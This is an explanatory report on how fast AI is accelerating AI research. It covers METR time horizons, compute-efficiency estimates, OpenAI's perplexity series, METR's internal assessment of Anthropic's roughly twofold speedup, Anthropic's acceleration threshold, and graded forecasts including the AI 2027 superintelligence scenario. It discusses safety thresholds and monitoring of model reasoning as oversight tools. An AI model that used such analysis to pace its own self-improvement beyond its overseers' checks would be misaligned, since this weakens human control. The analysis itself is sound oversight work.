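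Anthropic also concluded that AI hadn't doubled the company's pace. It credited human research for the gains and pointed out that it had only earlier, weaker models while building Mythos Preview, so any contribution from Mythos Preview itself would show up only in its successors. When Anthropic looked into staff claims from the first weeks that the model had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were smaller or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias because it had followed up only on the positive claims.

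Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend, and Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, from late May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, the public models alone were still consistent with Mythos Preview being a single step and the underlying rate of progress being unchanged, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

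### The time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time, which is easier to picture than ECI points. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. The time people needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find its time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

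If a model succeeds on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. The two-hour figure doesn't measure how long the model can work, since it may finish those tasks in minutes, and it still fails half of them.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, which discusses METR's January 2026 revision, puts the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and three months for those released in 2025 alone. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, while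 doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by almost 11.

This change matches the ECI's break in 2024, but it is only partly independent evidence because both measures rely heavily on coding. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 was above trend on the 50% horizon but on trend or slightly below it on the 80% horizon. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure, and one reported that some METR staff thought so too.

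Todd had proposed using Mythos Preview's 80% horizon to test whether the model was ahead of trend. Anthropic's index implied a horizon of about six hours. METR estimated three hours, compared with about one hour for Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, that increase would normally take a little over six months. The result supports a jump, though a smaller one than the index implied, and it depends on two noisy estimates.

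#### Why the readings stopped

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By 2026 it was running out of tasks that were too hard for the best models. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers almost four doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration during those months was real.

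Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, the most METR could measure reliably, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The longest task in the set took people about 30 hours, so very few tasks could help distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. If a set contains only five such tasks, solving three instead of two can change the estimate substantially.

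In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues released an updated version with tasks that would take people far longer, though METR had to estimate some of the times. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon still doubles every 3.6 months. That is close to the rate since 2024, so this series doesn't show a second acceleration.

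METR also added tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to coding, so the week-long horizon may be weak evidence of how soon AI could run a research program.

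#### How much the horizon means

Marcus and Ernest Davis argue in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the hours on METR's chart are arbitrary. One could assemble a set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds, and another set that takes them 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half of each right. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic, because software can score them and they rarely penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

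These are strong objections to reading the hours literally, but they matter less for the doubling time. If METR's human testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would stay the same. But the trend would mislead if models improved faster on METR's tasks than on real work. Naam argues that this has happened, because the 80% horizon he derives from OpenAI's internal records grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. In that case, a laboratory could have a steep capability trend and still get much less additional help from each new model.

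### Compute needed for a fixed capability

Capability trends reflect both better research and larger training runs. Efficiency measures are meant to exclude the effect of larger runs by tracking how much the compute needed to reach the same capability falls each year.

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. They first compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data, to see how much extra compute alone improves capability. They then subtracted that effect from the progress of the best models and attributed the rest to better algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls about 6-fold a year.

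The first step makes the result very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families. LLaMA and LLaMA 2 imply yearly efficiency gains of 5-fold and 4-fold, but LLaMA 3.1 implies 20-fold, and they couldn't explain the difference. Their full range runs from 1-fold, which means no improvement, to 50-fold a year, which means a training run that costs $50 million this year would cost $1 million next year.

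Some of this uncertainty may cancel out in calculations about feedback. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency grows more slowly, 3-fold a year, but that each doubling adds 4.5 ECI points. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that a doubling adds less than 3 points. Under both sets of assumptions, better algorithms contribute about 7 points a year.

A change in the rate of efficiency progress would be better evidence about research than a change in the capability slope. But outsiders can't easily track it, because many laboratories stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024.

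Public competitions avoid this problem by fixing the target. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 recorded improvements cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes about two years later. That is a 33-fold speed-up, or nearly 6-fold a year, which agrees with the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, although some tricks that work on a tiny model may not work on a large one.

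METR used the speedrun to compare the cost of improvements by AI and by people. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each additional 1 percent of speed. Six AI models started from a highly optimized record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gain distinguishable from random noise, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR's estimates of the *expenditure horizon*, the budget below which AI is better value than people and above which it is worse, ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, but this approach measures AI's own contribution to efficiency, which a trend line can't isolate.

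### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the *perplexity* of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep these figures secret. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4's log-perplexity of 0.91 means that it gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 percent on a typical prediction, and a log-perplexity of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

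| Model or level | Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent upgrade | 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further capabilities that OpenAI can't predict |

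The measure covers only pretraining. Teaching a model to reason through a problem can make it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Those years include the faster rise in the ECI, so OpenAI's gains must have come mainly from later stages of training. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the pause happened because OpenAI was short of chips for much larger pretraining runs and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

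Perplexity then improved steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation". It also says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The company didn't publish a breakdown, so the steeper trend shows that pretraining improved faster but not how much AI contributed.

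The curve's shape could also be partly an artifact, a concern Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI acknowledges that the test data, taken from its own codebase, are limited. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, the loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00 for a model that predicts the file equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, it could have hidden some progress after GPT-4.

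No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, so the same line on the chart could mean steady progress or a sharp acceleration. If the lowest possible score were 0.6, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and a step from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. If it were 0.3, the two steps would remove similar shares, 12 and 13 percent.

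Pachocki wants laboratories to use perplexity, along with other measurements, to pace development. They would agree not to pass a set level until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Companies would first have to make their figures comparable. Microsoft has already reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, but it had OpenAI's permission to use the test data and uses the same tokenizer. Measuring error per byte of text instead of per token would remove the need for a shared tokenizer, though companies would still need shared test data.

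A limit on perplexity would mainly restrict pretraining. A lab that kept to the limit could still make its models much more capable with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

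## METR's assessment inside Anthropic and the company's own threshold

Public trend lines leave out a laboratory's unreleased models and the compute behind its training runs. METR staff could see both while working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. On November 5, METR published two documents, an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and a review of the public statements on that subject in the company's August Risk Report. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Anthropic's safety policy sets its acceleration threshold at about the same level.

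### What METR saw

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

METR's own list of what it could see, which thezvi quotes, covers nearly every kind of evidence discussed so far. It includes:

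- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- surveys of uplift by team
- counts of code and pull requests
- spending on AI agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews had a wide scope, but it was fixed in advance and excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that METR needed, judging it too sensitive to share.

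Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data for it, ran analyses and commented on its work. METR believes they know more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration. Their help probably saved METR from many mistakes, but it also means that METR often relied on the people it was checking for its view of the data. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions. He didn't claim that its evidence was also independent of Anthropic, and it could hardly have been, since Anthropic's researchers collected some of the data.

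METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, so there is less reason to suspect confirmation bias in its assessment. It reasoned that because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that some disagreement remained within the team.

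### From benchmark scores to 1.9

METR's main measurement compares how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also describes the speedup in terms of time, saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025 (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*).

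Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that its best models had been gaining about 13.6 AECI points a year before Claude Mythos Preview. At 1.9 times that rate, they would gain about 26 points a year. The April estimate used only eight models, so a single unusual model can noticeably change the estimated rate.

The confidence interval covers only this kind of noise, not the analyst's choices, such as where to put the break or which models to count. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied those choices. A ratio of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration to explain.

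The ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers instead of only Anthropic's. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case the 1.9 is measured from too low a base. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to real capability and the 1.4 misleading. Comparing the same models on new tasks that no developer could have trained for would test the second explanation.

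### The weight of the unreleased models

The 1.9 depends heavily on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August Risk Report and said it had no plans to release the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

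Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

It makes sense to include unreleased models, since the question is how fast Anthropic's research is going, and the company's researchers use these models long before customers do. But the dates have to be comparable. Suppose an analyst dates public models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of training, and a typical model is released two months after its training ends. The newest models then appear on the chart two months too early. Progress that took 14 months appears to have taken 12, and a true ratio of 1.63 would show up as 1.9. Dating every model by the end of its training avoids the problem, but outsiders rarely know those dates.

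### Tasks that are easy to check

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", the kind that software or a language model can grade. Such tasks make up most of what the AECI measures. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to messier work, such as deciding which research problem matters. In its latest time-horizon tests, models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. Even if progress on those tasks hadn't sped up at all, the AECI could still have shown a ratio of 1.9.

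Anthropic may also have improved its models unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate could be too high. If the company's normal pace was 25 percent faster than the pace METR measured for the baseline, the ratio drops from 1.9 to about 1.5. The concern is that Anthropic was behind other developers at the time and has since caught up. The baseline wasn't slow for the industry as a whole, since it begins in March 2024, about when progress across all developers sped up.

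Other considerations point the opposite way. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, according to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Automating more research could also speed things up again.

METR's overall judgment for October 2026 is therefore less precise than its measurement. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Anthropic would then have made between about 16 months and three years of progress, at the earlier rate, in the past year.

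### Why METR credits AI

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious possible cause, did not cause the acceleration. If compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it contributed to progress in both periods but can't explain why progress was faster in the second.

Outsiders can't check METR's compute data, but they can do a rough calculation from Ho and colleagues' estimate that training compute accounted for 6 of the 13 points gained each year. To raise the total 1.9-fold, to about 25 points, without any other change, compute would have had to contribute almost 18 points. It would have had to grow about 85-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Anthropic can't have kept that up, so compute is very unlikely to explain the whole rise.

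It could more easily explain part of it, since Mythos Preview may have been unusually large. METR's statement rules this out only if the jump in size was part of Anthropic's normal growth in compute, or the model was smaller than its price suggested. METR could check this in the internal data, which readers can't see.

METR got its more direct evidence about AI from interviews and surveys, including the Slack polls. It found the answers consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, although they are hard to interpret. Work done entirely by AI contributed less than AI assistance, but there were some signs that it would soon matter more.

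METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It thinks that AI's share has grown over time and that other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. Training compute is the only alternative explanation that the published findings firmly rule out. The acceleration could also have come from faster hiring, more chips for researchers' experiments or an unusually productive method. METR had data on headcount and efficiency, but it still lists causes other than AI among the reasons it might be overestimating.

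#### What 80 percent implies

If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate of 1.9 is 0.9 higher. AI's 80 percent share of that rise is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate from 1 to 1.72. This assumes that the effects of the different causes add. If the effects multiply instead, the 80 percent applies to the logarithm of the ratio, and AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. Both methods give about 1.7.

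The table uses the additive method, but the result depends much more on the inputs than on the method. METR is confident only that AI caused a majority of the acceleration, so AI's share could be just over half.

| Measured ratio | AI causes 50% of the rise | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
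| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 1.90 | 2.44 | 2.80 |

If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the measured ratio would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to have doubled the rate, assuming the causes add, or 2.4 if they multiply. Both values are inside the confidence interval but well above the central estimate.

These figures leave out the help that Anthropic's researchers already got from AI during the baseline period. The progress multiplier includes that help, because it compares October 2026 with a company that had no AI at all. Dario Amodei's guess of a speedup of about 5 percent in mid-2025 would raise 1.7 to about 1.8. For the multiplier to reach 2, AI would need to have sped up research by about a fifth throughout the baseline period, which is unlikely given the tools of early 2024.

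The calculation also combines a share for October 2026 with a ratio averaged over the preceding year. If the pace has kept rising, AI's current effect is larger than 1.7. Replacing 1.9 with METR's judgment of 2 for October gives about 1.75 to 1.8.

### Bottlenecks over the next year

METR also looked for limits that might stop progress from continuing or speeding up further. It found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk that better models will accelerate progress even more.

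If the finding is right, it bears on the dispute about whether a shortage of chips for experiments caps the speedup from AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle that dispute from public data, and METR saw far better data. But METR isn't confident in its answer. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and might have changed again with more. The finding also covers only twelve months, and a laboratory that has already ordered its chips for next year could have enough for that period and run short later.

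According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR found that experiments need less compute than skeptics think, or only that Anthropic has plenty of compute for now. The first finding would matter for every laboratory and for years.

### What the public cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company's redactions affect some of its steps more than others.

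| Step | Basis | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast | AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | The public models, on public benchmarks |
| The current pace is about double | METR's judgment of all the evidence | Only the AECI part |
| Training compute didn't cause the rise | Internal compute data | Whether compute could plausibly explain all of it |
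| AI causes about 80 percent of the rise | A guess informed by interviews, surveys and internal data | Very little |
| No firm bottleneck for 12 months | Internal data and analysis | Almost nothing |

METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish defended the secrecy on similar grounds, adding that speeding up other developers would worsen the risks METR worries about.

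His argument is strongest for research methods. If one new training technique explained much of the gain, describing it would help every competitor. The argument is weaker for ratios, such as how much faster Anthropic's training compute grew after October 2025 than before. Anthropic could publish that ratio without giving any amounts, and readers could then check one of METR's main steps. Competitors would learn something about Anthropic's spending but almost nothing about its methods.

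thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but thinks the report was worth the price. He suggests that Congress obtain the full version, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. A confidential review by the government would meet McCandlish's objection, because competitors wouldn't see the evidence. It wouldn't help the public directly, but METR's conclusions would no longer depend on one group's judgment.

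He also reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the part it was allowed to publish. That is possible, since METR says the redacted evidence was the most informative. But much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and informative evidence can widen a range as well as narrow it. METR's final range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the confidence interval from the AECI alone, so the redacted evidence evidently didn't resolve the uncertainty.

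Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out. A company in that position might want investors, but not regulators, to hear that its research has doubled in speed, so it is hard to say how the planned sale might have influenced its choice of redactions. McCandlish says the work with METR started earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress.

### How the threshold works

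Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy refers to a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which the company treats as AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. METR's figure of 1.9 is only indirect evidence that Anthropic has crossed this threshold, because it compares the present with the past and doesn't isolate the part of the rise that AI caused.

Anthropic's own statements about the pace changed within months.

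| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | AI is well short of doubling the pace |
| August 14 | Public Risk Report | Significantly faster, but less than double |
| August | Private Risk Report | Just below double, and possibly above it |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
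| November 5 | METR's assessment | About 2 times, mostly because of AI |
| November 10 | Second amendment to Anthropic's prospectus | Threshold met, on the basis of expected future models |

The figures don't form a single series. The Risk Report compares research at Anthropic with how it would go without AI, while METR's figure and the one in the Haiku 5.5 card are based on comparing the rise in benchmark scores with the rise in an earlier period. The figure for Opus 5.5 is a minimum. The drop from just below 2 in August to 1.5 in September therefore doesn't mean research slowed down.

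### The August Risk Report

In its Risk Report of August 14, which covers the period up to July 15, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One reason was that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. Failing a test is good evidence that a model can't yet do the work. Once the model passes, Anthropic needs other evidence that it can't speed up research dangerously, and the pace of research becomes more important.

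Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarizes the report as saying that AI made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which the central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

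METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a value of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Anthropic's public wording was defensible if its central estimate was below 2 and probably too high. But a reader told only that the figure is below 2 can't tell whether it is 1.2 or 1.97, which matters a great deal to anyone preparing for the threshold. The private estimate was also so uncertain that being just below the threshold meant little. Publishing the range would have avoided the problem without revealing anything about how the research was done.

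The report disclosed a lot that Anthropic could have kept to itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Thezvi says he had doubted the value of such reports but changed his mind, partly because this one contained so much new information, some of it alarming.

In its companion review, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give notice before research becomes dangerously fast, so a company can cross it while the danger is still small. The more important disagreement this time was about how much warning time was left, whereas in May METR had found that the February report didn't support its conclusion.

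### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' project, went further than the review. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration had already been crossed.

On METR's central figures, AI's contribution is between 1.7 and 1.8, slightly short of a doubling. Cotra's reading is still reasonable if "roughly" can include 1.8, and more so if the recent rise in some growth rates continues. The evidence can't distinguish 1.8 from 2, because METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace, with 80 percent of the rise due to AI, gives an AI contribution of 1.24 to 2.6. METR's word "plausible" fits that range better than a yes or no.

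In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic had filed its prospectus for investors, the S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On November 10, five days after METR's documents came out, Anthropic declared in a second amendment to the prospectus that the threshold had been met, based on expected future models.

The August report estimated how much AI was speeding up research with the models Anthropic had. Unlike that report and the other earlier determinations, the amendment relies on models still to come, so it doesn't establish whether AI had doubled the pace of research by July or by October. Its advantage is that it came early, because a company that waits for a benchmark trend to steepen may put its safeguards in place too late.

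Nobody can check a determination about future models when the company makes it. A company that sells shares can be sued for leaving important risks out of its prospectus, so it has a reason to declare a threshold met as soon as that seems likely. In August, Anthropic was not under this pressure and chose the more cautious claim about its speed.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. The third version of the policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, includes that change in a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces. Amodei has separately called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

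The analysis of Anthropic's pace that McCandlish promised on November 5 is also meant to cover where the company stands against the policy and its new safety and security steps. Readers could use it to check the determination in the prospectus only if it gave the range of the company's estimate for its current models, the estimate for the expected models, and the period it compares both with.

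## Forecasts extrapolated from the measured trends

Anthropic's November 10 determination was partly a forecast, because it relied on models the company expected to have later. Outsiders have also extrapolated the measured trends, and enough time has passed to compare some of their forecasts with what happened.

### What makes a forecast gradable

Grading a forecast requires a quantity, a date, a fixed way of measuring the quantity, a probability, and someone to decide the outcome. For example, a forecaster might give a 60 percent chance that Claude will lead at least half of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2027, as measured by the R&D Automation Index using its August 2026 definitions. Anthropic would settle the question by publishing the figure.

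Many forecasts about AI research lack a fixed measure. The skeptical post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. The post attaches no number to "meaningfully", so a critic and the forecaster could disagree about the outcome and have no way to settle it. The critic could point out that Anthropic's models already help to improve their successors, and the forecaster could answer that people supervise all of that work.

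In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt took Anthropic's loosely worded prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, defined it precisely enough to test, and put the chance of it coming true at around 6 percent. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also made intermediate predictions, which readers can check while there is still time to act on the main one.

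Readers can score a forecaster over many questions if the forecasts are given as probabilities. A common method squares the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, then averages the results. A lower average is better. A forecast of 6 percent scores 0.004 if the event doesn't happen and 0.88 if it does, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Most extrapolations of AI trends are lines on a chart with no probability, so readers can only measure how far off the line was.

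Writing forecasts down in advance also protects against remembering them as more accurate than they were. In December 2024, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence answered eleven survey questions about the end of 2025. The answers turned out to be somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI revenue, which the forecaster notes is the opposite of the conventional wisdom.

### The time-horizon trend

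METR's March 2025 paper reported that the 50% time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months for six years. It also said the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months. That faster rate was based on six models, and *METR Time Horizons* says it was "pretty speculative" at the time.

The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 11.4 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview at 13.4 months, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra at 18.3 months.

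| Doubling time | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.1 hours | 3.8 hours | 6 hours |
| 5 months | 4.9 hours | 6.4 hours | 13 hours |
| 4 months | 7.2 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
| 3 months | 14 hours | 22 hours | 69 hours |
| METR's reading | About 12 hours | At least 16 hours | About a working week |

The forecast from the seven-month doubling time was too low by a factor of about 4 for Opus 4.6, and by a factor of 6 or 7 by the time of Astra. Noise doesn't explain the miss, since even the bottom of METR's wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is above the forecast of 3.1 hours. The faster trend was much more accurate, and all three readings fit a doubling time between three and four months. The best forecast in March 2025 was therefore the one based on six recent models rather than on six years of data.

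METR changed its test suite twice, and each change makes the comparison slightly less exact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes on the original suite, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. It was 60 minutes on the January 2026 suite, which added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. Comparing 50 minutes on the old suite with 12 hours on the new one would give a doubling time of 3.0 months instead of 3.2. The Astra reading comes from the November suite, where METR had to estimate how long some of the tasks would take a person. These effects are small compared with a 12-fold rise in a year.

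A forecast can also exceed what the available tasks can measure. Todd used Anthropic's capability index to forecast that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. METR could neither confirm nor refute this because the longest task in its suite took people 30 hours. METR could test his forecast for the 80% horizon, which was six hours, twice the value METR measured.

*METR Time Horizons* also predicted, as a best guess, that progress would slow down again in 2026 and 2027. It argued that laboratories had been scaling up reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base, and would have to scale it more slowly once it took up a large part of their computing budgets. A chart in the post shows the doubling time returning to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown, although the forecast still has a year left.

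The same post predicted that if the fast pace continued, models would have a horizon of about six months in early 2028, which would probably be enough to speed up research inside AI companies about twofold. METR judged in November that Anthropic's pace had already doubled, mostly because of AI. At the time, the best public models had a horizon of about a week, though Anthropic's unreleased models may have had longer ones. If METR is right, the twofold speed-up came with a horizon perhaps 20 times shorter than the post had predicted would be needed, so even a correct forecast of the trend could have misdated the speed-up by more than a year.

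METR's March 2025 paper projected that by 2030 AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carried over to real software work. At the current rate, models could progress on the benchmark from Astra's week-long tasks to month-long ones (about 167 working hours) by about April 2027.

The forecast's "if" condition is harder to grade. METR had rated its tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale, on which writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Second Thoughts argued that the paper therefore provided little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, and that if anything it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The point about replacing workers still holds, but the point about aggressive forecasts depended on the seven-month doubling time.

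### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the story, AI takes over the company's coding in early 2027, and research by AI then leads to superintelligence by the end of the year. The writers, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, said they were highly uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

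The AI 2027 scenario gives dates and numbers but no overall probability. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved his median to 2028. Readers who treat the scenario as the group's central forecast are therefore judging the group by a date earlier than its lead author's median at the time.

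#### How its authors graded 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each prediction by pace. A score of 100 percent means events moved as fast as predicted, and 50 percent means half as fast. The overall score was about 65 percent.

| Quantity | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
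| Annualized revenue of the leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

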